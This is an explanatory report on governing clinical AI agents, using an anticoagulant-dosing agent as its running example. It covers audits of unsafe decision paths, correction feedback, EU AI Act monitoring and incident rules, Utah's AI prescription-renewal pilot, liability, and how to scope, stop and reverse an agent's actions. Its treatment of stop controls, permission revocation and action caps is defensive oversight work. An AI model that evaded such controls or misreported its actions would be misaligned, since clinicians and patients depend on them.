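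When the signs point to unchecked approvals, it makes sense to check workload first. If the four-second approvals cluster on mornings when 60 proposals arrive at once, talking to individual doctors won't fix much.

### ClinTraj: right diagnoses reached by unsafe routes

A review that looks only at how cases ended can miss dangerous decisions made earlier. Chen and colleagues developed an audit, ClinTraj, to measure how common such decisions are. They replayed 300 cases step by step: 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 to a cardiology service in the United States, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each step, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and decided on tests, treatments and whether the patient could go home. Seven systems worked on the Chinese admissions, and four of those also worked on the other two sets.

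A language model scored every decision for clinical soundness and, separately, for potential harm. People with clinical backgrounds then scored a weighted sample of 300 complete runs, and the researchers based their main results on these human scores, corrected for the weighting.

Among the runs on Chinese admissions that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm (95% confidence interval 42.9 to 66.9). The share was 76.2% for the American admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only on the Chinese admissions, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of them, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure on the Chinese admissions was leaving out something urgent, and the second most common was settling on a diagnosis too early.

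These figures describe AI working alone on old records, with no clinician intervening between decisions and no patient receiving the treatments. The raters also agreed least about "potential harm". Even if the true share were half as large, a hospital that audited its AI by checking discharge diagnoses would still miss a great deal.

The second part of ClinTraj tested what happens when someone corrects the AI. The researchers continued each of 150 runs from its first error in four ways: with no feedback, with a bare instruction to reconsider, with a structured correction giving the problem, the right action and the reason, and with the same correction in ordinary prose.

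| Result | After a bare rejection | After a structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fixed the original error at the next step | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| It fixed the error and the whole decision was defensible | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Prose worked about as well as the structured version (72.6%), so the content of the correction mattered rather than its format. This suggests that a "reject" button is a poor way to give the anticoagulant agent feedback if it will keep working on the same patient. A written correction such as "The weight is two years old, so keep the current dose and weigh her today" would be much better.

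The last row is harder to explain. Few of the corrections introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI kept relying on a correction after the facts had changed, but they haven't established this. It could easily happen with the 78-year-old woman. At 86 kg and with a creatinine of 1.2, she should stay on her dose. If her creatinine rises to 1.5 the next day, her kidney estimate falls to 42 and she needs a lower dose, but an agent that has stored "keep the current dose" as the doctor's instruction may not propose a reduction. Corrections should therefore include a reason and an expiry condition, and reviewers should read the corrected action and the next few after it.

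ClinTraj also gives reason for caution about automating the review. The language model in this study rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the human reference. A hospital could still use such a model to read the entire log, which staff may not have time to do, and choose which cases a pharmacist reads first, but it shouldn't report the model's count as an error rate.

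### From a finding to a change

Mui and colleagues classify each case by what exposed the weakness, how the risk arose, how it affected care and what the hospital will do about it. In one example, an AI recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for an older patient on warfarin, which is the combination that the Philadelphia alert was meant to block. The need to choose an antibiotic for someone on warfarin exposed the weakness, which was a failure to recognise the interaction. The remedies include a fixed-rule interaction check and a pharmacist's review of high-risk combinations.

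In Dr Keller's case, the old weight exposed the weakness, and the remedies would be a limit on how old a recorded weight can be and a new screen layout. Each remedy needs a named owner and a deadline, and someone has to check the next sample to see whether it worked.

Two reviewers who applied this scheme to five invented cases agreed on all 20 classifications. Both co-wrote the paper, so outsiders may agree less often. Nobody has yet tested whether such reviews prevent later errors.

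When reviewers find a problem, they should also check whether it affected other patients. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool that clinicians use to search and summarise records. The health system logged every use of its saved tasks, including the response and its sources, so it could trace which users a defect had affected and retest the tasks after a model change. In the anticoagulant case, the hospital could list every approved dose that relied on an old weight and contact the patients still taking those doses.

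Each hospital largely decides for itself how bad a result must be before it acts. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found one guideline, which gave limited advice on measures and statistics. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a more recent review of reviews, still leaves the question of which measures should trigger action to future studies. The hospital should set its thresholds before it sees the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain away poor ones.

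### Three layers in a radiology department

The pharmacist's review works only if her findings reach people who can change the software or its use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of oversight and applies them to software that looks for bleeding and strokes on head CT scans.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The AI's findings against the image and the patient's history | Override the AI, look again, ask for a second opinion |
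| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, for example weekly or monthly | Retrain the model, change the screen or training, restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Audit findings, incident notifications and patients' claims | Require retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

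In one example, a radiologist notices a false finding and corrects the report for that patient. A clinical safety officer sees similar corrections accumulating and considers their effect on treatment. A governance committee can then limit the software to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report to the vendor. The safety officer can see this pattern only if the radiologist records the reason for each correction.

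Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities. They haven't tested whether departments that use it harm fewer patients. They also list the risk that, with more layers of oversight, people in each layer can assume that someone in another is watching. In a small hospital, the same two people might sit on all the internal committees, and one pharmacist with the power to restrict the agent could be more useful than the full structure.

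### How many hospitals keep reviewing

There is little published evidence of continuing review. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. This finding doesn't support Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once software goes live, because the sample is small and research papers often end soon after a launch. A hospital may review cases every month without anyone publishing it.

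*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals did some monitoring after implementation in 2024, though most of those had no continuous check for gradual changes in performance. This monitoring may be little more than a dashboard, so the share of hospitals where clinicians review individual cases is probably lower.

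*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports one working example, which combines scoring rubrics, live feedback from clinicians and technical monitoring for an agent built into the health record. It also notes that real implementations remain rare compared with the number of proposed frameworks. The health system with the record-search tool had 752 saved tasks, which staff had run 15,322 times, but only two had completed central review for use across the organisation. The organisation lets anyone write a task, logs everything, and reviews each task more thoroughly the more people it reaches.

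### Post-market monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale, following a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including data from deployers where relevant. The provider uses this data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 14, so the provider arguably has to check whether people can still oversee the system effectively in use, as well as whether the doses are right. Makers of medical devices can build this monitoring into the surveillance they already carry out under the MDR, if the protection is equivalent.

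The provider is also the only party that can easily pool reviews from many hospitals to detect rare errors. If 50 hospitals used the same version of the anticoagulant agent and each reviewed 60 random cases a year against the same standard, they would review 3,000 cases in total. Finding no severe errors in that sample would rule out a severe error rate above roughly 0.1%. Each hospital would need ten hours of a pharmacist's time a year. Article 26 requires hospitals to pass relevant information to the provider, but neither article sets up a shared sample, so the contract or the provider's instructions would have to require one.

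### Incident reports under Article 73

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. For most high-risk systems, these include a death, serious harm to someone's health and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

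For medical devices, the duty is much narrower. The provider reports an incident under the AI Act only if it breached fundamental rights rules. Deaths and injuries go through the MDR's own reporting system, so the provider doesn't have to report the same injury twice. If the agent lowered doses too often for patients from one ethnic group, that might be unlawful discrimination, which the provider would report under the AI Act. If a patient had a stroke after one of those doses, the provider would report the stroke under the MDR.

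Under Article 26, a deployer such as the hospital must inform the provider immediately when it identifies a serious incident, and then inform the distributor and the authority. The article doesn't repeat the exception for devices, so on a literal reading the hospital would have to notify the AI Act authority of the stroke even though the company would not.

The MDR is broader than the AI Act in some respects. It counts an incident as serious if it *might have led* to death or a serious deterioration in health, while the AI Act's definition covers only incidents that did lead to harm. The MDR also counts use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features, so the screen that hid the date of the weight could be reportable even though the software calculated as its designers intended. The usual deadline is again 15 days, or 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration.

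Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. A rise in wrong doses based on outdated patient weights might meet that test across many hospitals before any one hospital had seen enough cases to be concerned.

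## Actions without case-by-case approval, and how to stop and reverse them

When a hospital delegates an action to an AI system, it decides once for a whole class of patients, and the system then acts without a doctor approving each case. The hospital needs a precise list of what the system may do and a reliable way to stop it and undo its actions. AI already screens the eyes of people with diabetes without case-by-case approval. Utah is testing this for prescription renewals, though most of its results so far seem to come from renewals that a doctor checked first.

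### A written list of permissions

Doctors and nurses have a scope of practice, which is the set of things their licence and employer allow them to do. Liu and Liu adapt the idea to software. Their *automation scope of practice* records a system's permissions and the conditions under which it may use them. If the hospital let the anticoagulant agent lower doses itself on two wards, the record could look like this:

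| Part of the scope | Entry for the anticoagulant agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Lower the dose from 20 mg to 15 mg once a day. It may not raise a dose, stop the drug or choose another one. |
| Patients | Adults on wards 6 and 7 who weigh at least 45 kg and have no sign of bleeding |
| Data it needs | A weight from the past week and two kidney results from separate blood samples |
| Limits | One change per patient per admission, and four changes a day in total |
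| Cases for a doctor | A kidney estimate between 45 and 55, recorded dehydration, a new interacting drug, or data that conflict |
| Notice | A message to the ward doctor and the pharmacist at least four hours before the next dose |
| Owner and expiry | The chief pharmacist. The permission ends after six months unless she renews it. |

The 78-year-old woman's recorded weight is two years old, so the agent would have to leave her dose to the doctor. After a nurse weighs her at 86 kg, the doctor still decides, because her estimate of 52 is too close to the limit of 50.

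The daily cap guards against unforeseen faults. Two wards normally produce about eight changes a week, so a fifth change in one day would happen by chance only about twice a year. If the laboratory changed its units and half the ward's patients wrongly appeared to have failing kidneys, the agent would stop after four patients.

The record system should enforce these limits through the permissions of the agent's account, which block a disallowed order even if the agent misreads its instructions. The four-hour notice gives the doctor a chance to object, but her silence isn't approval, so the action is still delegated.

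Utah's draft law of 24 November would require hospitals to keep records on every AI tool, including tools that only advise. According to Nonalgorithmic, a hospital would have to record which version is running, which patients the tool serves, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review it and who is told about a failure.

### Evidence for the permission, and what ends it

Liu and Liu pair the scope with an *autonomy safety case*, which links the system's authority to evidence from the place where it will work and states the remaining risks. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. For the anticoagulant agent, the hospital would have to argue that the agent can safely make this one change on these two wards.

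The best evidence would come from a period in which doctors still confirm every order. A pharmacist who hasn't seen the agent's answer could choose the dose for each patient inside the proposed scope, and the hospital could compare it with the agent's dose. The doctors' approval rate would be a poor substitute, because doctors who miss half of the wrong doses can have the same approval rate as a perfect reviewer.

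The safety case should also name the risks that remain despite the limits, such as unrecorded dehydration, and the person who accepts those risks.

Liu and Liu propose three responses when the supporting conditions fail: withholding an action, downgrading the system's authority or suspending its actions. If one patient has no recent weight, the agent withholds that patient's change. If the company releases a new software version, the hospital could downgrade the agent so that doctors confirm each order again until a pharmacist has checked a fresh sample. If the pharmacist finds a dangerous dose that the scope allowed, she should suspend the agent, because the scope is wrong.

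These are proposals, and Liu and Liu want independent studies of whether they are feasible, how much work they take and how they affect care. They could take a lot of work in a hospital with twenty agents, each with its own scope, evidence and expiry date.

### Reading diabetic eye images without a specialist

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks the images without a specialist reading them first. It then refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another test in 12 months, or reports that the images aren't good enough.

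Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software at ten primary care sites in the 900-person trial that Sánchez describes. It found 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the software would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 other patients unnecessarily.

Much of the oversight is built into the design. The software answers one question about one group of patients, staff have to deal with unusable images, and a specialist examines everyone it refers before any treatment begins. The design's weak point is a false all-clear, which may go unnoticed until the patient's next annual test.

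Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic, with results during the visit, or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. Staff might have achieved much of the same gain by photographing the eyes at the clinic and sending the images to a specialist, so the trial supports convenient screening more clearly than it supports delegation to AI.

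### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, a riskier action, under a contract that waives some of the state's licensing rules. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list of about 190. The AI can't start a drug, alter a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

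The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The AI checks a prescription database, and if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests. It sends complex or contradictory cases to a doctor and can send the rest straight to a pharmacy. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, and both they and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

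Doctors' involvement declines in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10%, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

Deseret News (2026) reports a stricter condition for leaving Phase One, requiring 250 refills in each of nine drug classes. With only 250 patients in total, doctors would see little more than one patient per drug on the list, and even if they found no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The agreement also lists measures such as how often the AI and doctors agree, but sets no pass mark for them.

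The list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two anticoagulants whose dose can depend on kidney function. Suppose the 78-year-old woman goes home on such a drug and her kidneys slowly get worse. Her old dose may now be too high, and the AI would need to recognise that and call a doctor, even though the renewal looks routine. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises a critique by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. They write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," and they found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

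Utah's doctors had little say in the program. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused a day later. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That was a fair answer about Phase One, but the board objected mainly to what would follow it.

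About three months after launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

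The newest figures cover January to September 2026. Nonalgorithmic, using data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained, reports that patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing renewals for the state, and in 13 cases both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

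The published account doesn't give the number of renewals reviewed, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 13 cases. The 97% is also hard to interpret, because a doctor who sees the AI's decision before making her own may go along with it. If Deseret News is right about the threshold, fewer than 600 completed renewals aren't enough to have met it in all nine classes. The figures would then be weak evidence of how the AI performs without a doctor's approval.

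Phase Three would produce even less evidence, because a 5–10% sample of fewer than 70 completed renewals a month would be three to seven cases.

Utah expanded the experiment anyway in October, announcing further pilots in areas including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk but warns that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to much broader ones.

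### The American Medical Association and its critics

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, adopted policies at its annual meeting under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Its standing policy, reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), calls for a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions". That person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, and the greater the possible harm, the earlier the physician should step in. Tyroch's own resolution would go further, with model laws against using AI to replace a physician in prescribing or managing care.

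In October, the AMA published a framework for agentic AI. According to Bruce (2026) in *AMA*, its central demand is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence.

One argument for the AMA's position is that doctors learn things from contact with patients. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. A doctor may discover such a change by accident, but an AI has to ask the right question to find it. The 13 disputed renewals also suggest that doctors notice problems the system misses.

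Critics argue that routine approval adds delay and, as systems improve, causes more mistakes than it prevents. Emanuel and his co-authors made this case in *JAMA* in August, citing the evidence on clinicians and AI discussed earlier. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, real medical tasks by 2030. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) also objects that hospitals now give AI only a supportive role and leave every decision to clinicians.

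Doctronic also argues in its proposal to Utah that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questionnaire may be more thorough than the ordinary care it replaces. This is a good reply to Smith, who describes a proper appointment rather than a refill that a busy doctor signs between patients. But nobody has published a comparison of the AI's renewals with ordinary ones.

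The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, answered the *JAMA* essay by distinguishing medical tasks from medicine as a whole. He told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that merely carrying out a diagnostic test doesn't amount to practising medicine. Most of the delegated actions in question are single tasks, so Whyte concedes a good deal by drawing this distinction. It is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a doctor must approve each task.

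The two sides are closer than they appear. The AMA's policy allows exceptions, and its billing codes have included one for autonomous analysis of eye images since 2021. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) describes physicians helping to decide where human oversight remains essential, which implies that it isn't essential everywhere. Both sides also have interests at stake, since the AMA represents doctors whose work AI might replace and two of the *JAMA* authors have money in health AI.

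The AMA wants proof before AI systems act autonomously. On present evidence, that is right for anticoagulants, because no trial has compared dose changes delegated to the system with those a clinician confirms. It is a weaker reason to keep doctors approving low-risk, easily reversed actions, such as booking a blood test.

### Who answers for an error the doctor approved

A confirmation step can protect the company more than the patient. If a doctor approves a wrong dose, she is the most visible person to blame, even if she had no realistic chance of catching the mistake. Some researchers call a clinician in this position a liability sink and compare her to the driver of a partly automated car that hands back control less than a second before a crash.

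Dr Keller approved the lower dose in four seconds, on a screen that hid when the patient's weight had been recorded. She is partly to blame, because she could have opened the chart. But the company designed the screen, and the hospital chose it and decided how many proposals she had to review that morning.

Under Utah's draft law, a clinician who acts on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. Dr Keller would probably benefit, though a jury might think any careful doctor checks a weight. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

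For systems that act before a clinician reviews the case, the draft places malpractice liability on whoever controls them. A controller is anyone with the authority or practical ability to deploy, configure, constrain or disable the system, and a patient could recover full damages from any one controller. Read literally, the definition could include a hospital just because it has a stop button. Legislators should fix the definition, because a hospital shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by giving up the power to stop a dangerous system.

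AMA policy would make developers of autonomous AI accept liability for failures of the system itself and carry insurance for them. It would also protect physicians who had no reason to know of a safety problem. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and Utah's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to a critique by researchers that Nonalgorithmic summarises.

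Jurors may also punish doctors for disagreeing with AI. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI, 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleeding, and 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand.

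The participants judged a written case individually, rather than deliberating as a jury after a trial. Still, a doctor who knows these results has a selfish reason to accept the agent's proposal when she is unsure. The hospital can counter this by recording the agent's false-alarm rate and making clear that it will defend a reasoned refusal.

The EU's AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't specify who must compensate an injured patient. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025, so the liability of a doctor in Dr Keller's position in Europe would depend on national malpractice law. The patient could also claim against the company under product liability rules.

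### How far Article 14 allows delegation

Article 14 allows an AI system to act before a person reviews the case if human oversight matches the risks, but the Act gives no scale for how much oversight is enough. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* similarly finds that governance frameworks in general don't clearly define how oversight should increase with autonomy.

Eye screening fits Article 14 fairly easily, because the software only sorts patients, and staff can send anyone to a specialist regardless of the result. A prescription renewal service could also fit if doctors could cancel a renewal before the patient collected the medicine. The hospital would need a version of the anticoagulant agent that the provider had designed to act on its own and had assessed for that use.

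Medicines law may be a bigger obstacle than Article 14. The EU's medicines directive defines a prescription as one that a qualified professional issues, so an agent couldn't prescribe in its own name. A doctor might instead write an order in advance for "20 mg, or 15 mg if kidney function falls below 50" and let the agent choose the dose. Whether that counts as a valid prescription would depend on national law.

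### How recoverable an action is

Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* that past accuracy is not enough to justify delegating to AI that moves machines or patients if nobody can recover from a failure. They propose limiting a system's authority according to whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or treat its effects, and whether the possible harm is bounded. The same questions are useful for orders in a health record.

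| Question | Booking a blood test | Lowering an anticoagulant dose |
|---|---|---|
| Would someone notice an error? | Probably, when the nurse comes to take the blood | Often not, because too low a dose causes no symptoms until a clot forms |
| Can someone interrupt the action? | Until the nurse takes the blood | Until the patient takes the next tablet |
| Can someone reverse it or treat its effects? | The ward cancels the test | The doctor can correct later doses, but may be unable to undo a stroke |
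| How large can the harm be? | An unnecessary needle prick | Death or lasting disability |

The delay between an action and its discovery matters most for the anticoagulant. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* identifies this delay as the relevant safety variable and predicts that it will grow as autonomy increases. If the agent lowers the dose at 09:40 and the patient takes the tablet at 18:00, the ward has more than eight hours to correct the error before it affects the patient. If nobody notices for eight months, as in Dr Keller's case, the patient takes about 240 wrong doses.

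### Disregarding, overriding and reversing a dose change

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. Each becomes harder once the agent acts on its own.

A doctor can disregard a proposed change by not approving it, but a change the system makes without approval is already in the record when she hears about it. To have the same choice about automatic changes, she needs to be able to exclude a patient in advance. For example, if she knows that a patient's kidneys will recover after a night of fluids, she could switch off automatic changes for that patient until morning.

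The doctor overrides the agent by entering a different dose. If she restores 20 mg at noon and the agent runs again at one o'clock, it may find the same low kidney estimate and lower the dose again. Her order should block further automatic changes for that patient. The agent can still propose a change when new results arrive, but it should send the proposal to her for approval.

When the doctor reverses the agent's change, the old dose may no longer be right. Suppose she discovers in the afternoon that the morning's estimate used the wrong weight. By then, the patient may have a new kidney result or a new drug that interacts with the anticoagulant. The system should show her the old order and the current data, and let her decide whether to restore the old dose.

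She also needs to undo the effects of the change. The pharmacy may have sent up 15 mg tablets, and the discharge letter may already list the lower dose. The woman's family doctor kept renewing 15 mg because nobody had corrected the information the hospital had sent out.

### Doses the patient has already taken

Software cannot reverse a dose the patient has swallowed. If she took 15 mg when she should have had 20 mg, the doctor or pharmacist has to decide whether to give the missing 5 mg or return to the right dose the next day. The agent shouldn't make up the difference automatically, because a late extra dose could overlap with the next one.

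If the agent instead left her on too high a dose, the doctor might delay the next tablet, check her kidney function and blood count, and watch for bleeding. Some anticoagulants can be counteracted with other drugs, but doctors generally keep these for serious bleeding or urgent surgery because they can lead to clots. The ward should also tell the patient what happened and which symptoms to report after she goes home.

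### Correcting the record without erasing it

The record has to show both the right dose and the mistake. The doctor should end the 15 mg order, give the reason and enter a new order for 20 mg. The old order stays visible with its author, time and status. If she deleted the old order, the record would show that a nurse gave 15 mg against an order for 20 mg, so the nurse would seem to have made the error.

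The German Civil Code allows a correction to a patient record only if the original content and the time of the change remain recognisable. The FHIR data standard has a status for orders entered in error, so software can exclude a mistaken order from the current medication list without deleting it.

A wrong weight needs to be handled the same way. If someone corrects only the dose, the agent may read the same weight from two years ago next week and repeat the mistake.

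### Stopping in a safe state

A stop button must leave the patient with a sensible order, whatever the agent was doing at that moment.

| When the stop arrives | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The agent is still calculating | The old order stays active, and the ward doctor gets the case because the old dose may be too high |
| The record system is replacing the order | It completes the replacement or restores the old order, so the patient never has two orders or none |
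| The new order is in the record, but nobody has verified it | A pharmacist checks it before the next dose |
| The new order is verified, but the agent hasn't booked the follow-up blood test | The order stays, and the missing test goes to the doctor as a task |

The stop has to work even if the agent is faulty. The hospital should therefore be able to revoke the agent account's permission to write to the record, instead of only telling the agent to halt.

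Stopping the agent doesn't correct what it has already done. Suppose a pharmacist notices on Thursday that the laboratory changed its units on Monday. Suspending the agent keeps it from setting more wrong doses on Friday, but at four changes a day, up to 16 patients may already be on a wrong dose. Stopping the agent should immediately produce a list of every change it has made since a chosen time, starting with the patients whose next dose is due soonest.

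### Who can stop it, and how care continues

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. Any nurse or doctor on the ward could exclude one patient from automatic changes. The duty pharmacist could suspend the agent throughout the hospital without first proving that it is faulty, since another round of doses could be wrong by the time there is proof. Restarting it could require signatures from both the chief pharmacist and a senior doctor, after someone has found the cause and tested the repair. The company should be able to disable a faulty version everywhere, but should warn hospitals first if possible so that they can take over the work.

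Utah's agreement with Doctronic shows why these powers need to be settled in advance. The state's AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, while the medical board can only advise. When the board's doctors asked for a suspension, they had to persuade the office that had approved the pilot.

Once the agent is off, hospital staff have to find the patients who need a new dose and calculate the doses by hand. At four proposals a week on each of ten wards, the calculations would take about an hour a day if each took ten minutes. Finding the patients would take another two hours a day if 60 patients take the drug and a pharmacist spends two minutes on each. A simple laboratory report listing patients on the drug whose kidney results have changed would shorten the search without using the agent.

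Staff must also know when the agent is off. A doctor who is used to automatic changes may assume an unchanged dose means the patient's kidneys are fine. A notice beside each anticoagulant order, such as "Automatic dose checks are off. Check kidney function yourself", would warn them.

The hospital could rehearse a shutdown twice a year, for instance by switching the agent off on one ward for a day. When staff switch it back on, the agent should discard any unfinished work and start from current results. Otherwise it might act on a kidney result from Monday that a doctor already dealt with on Wednesday.
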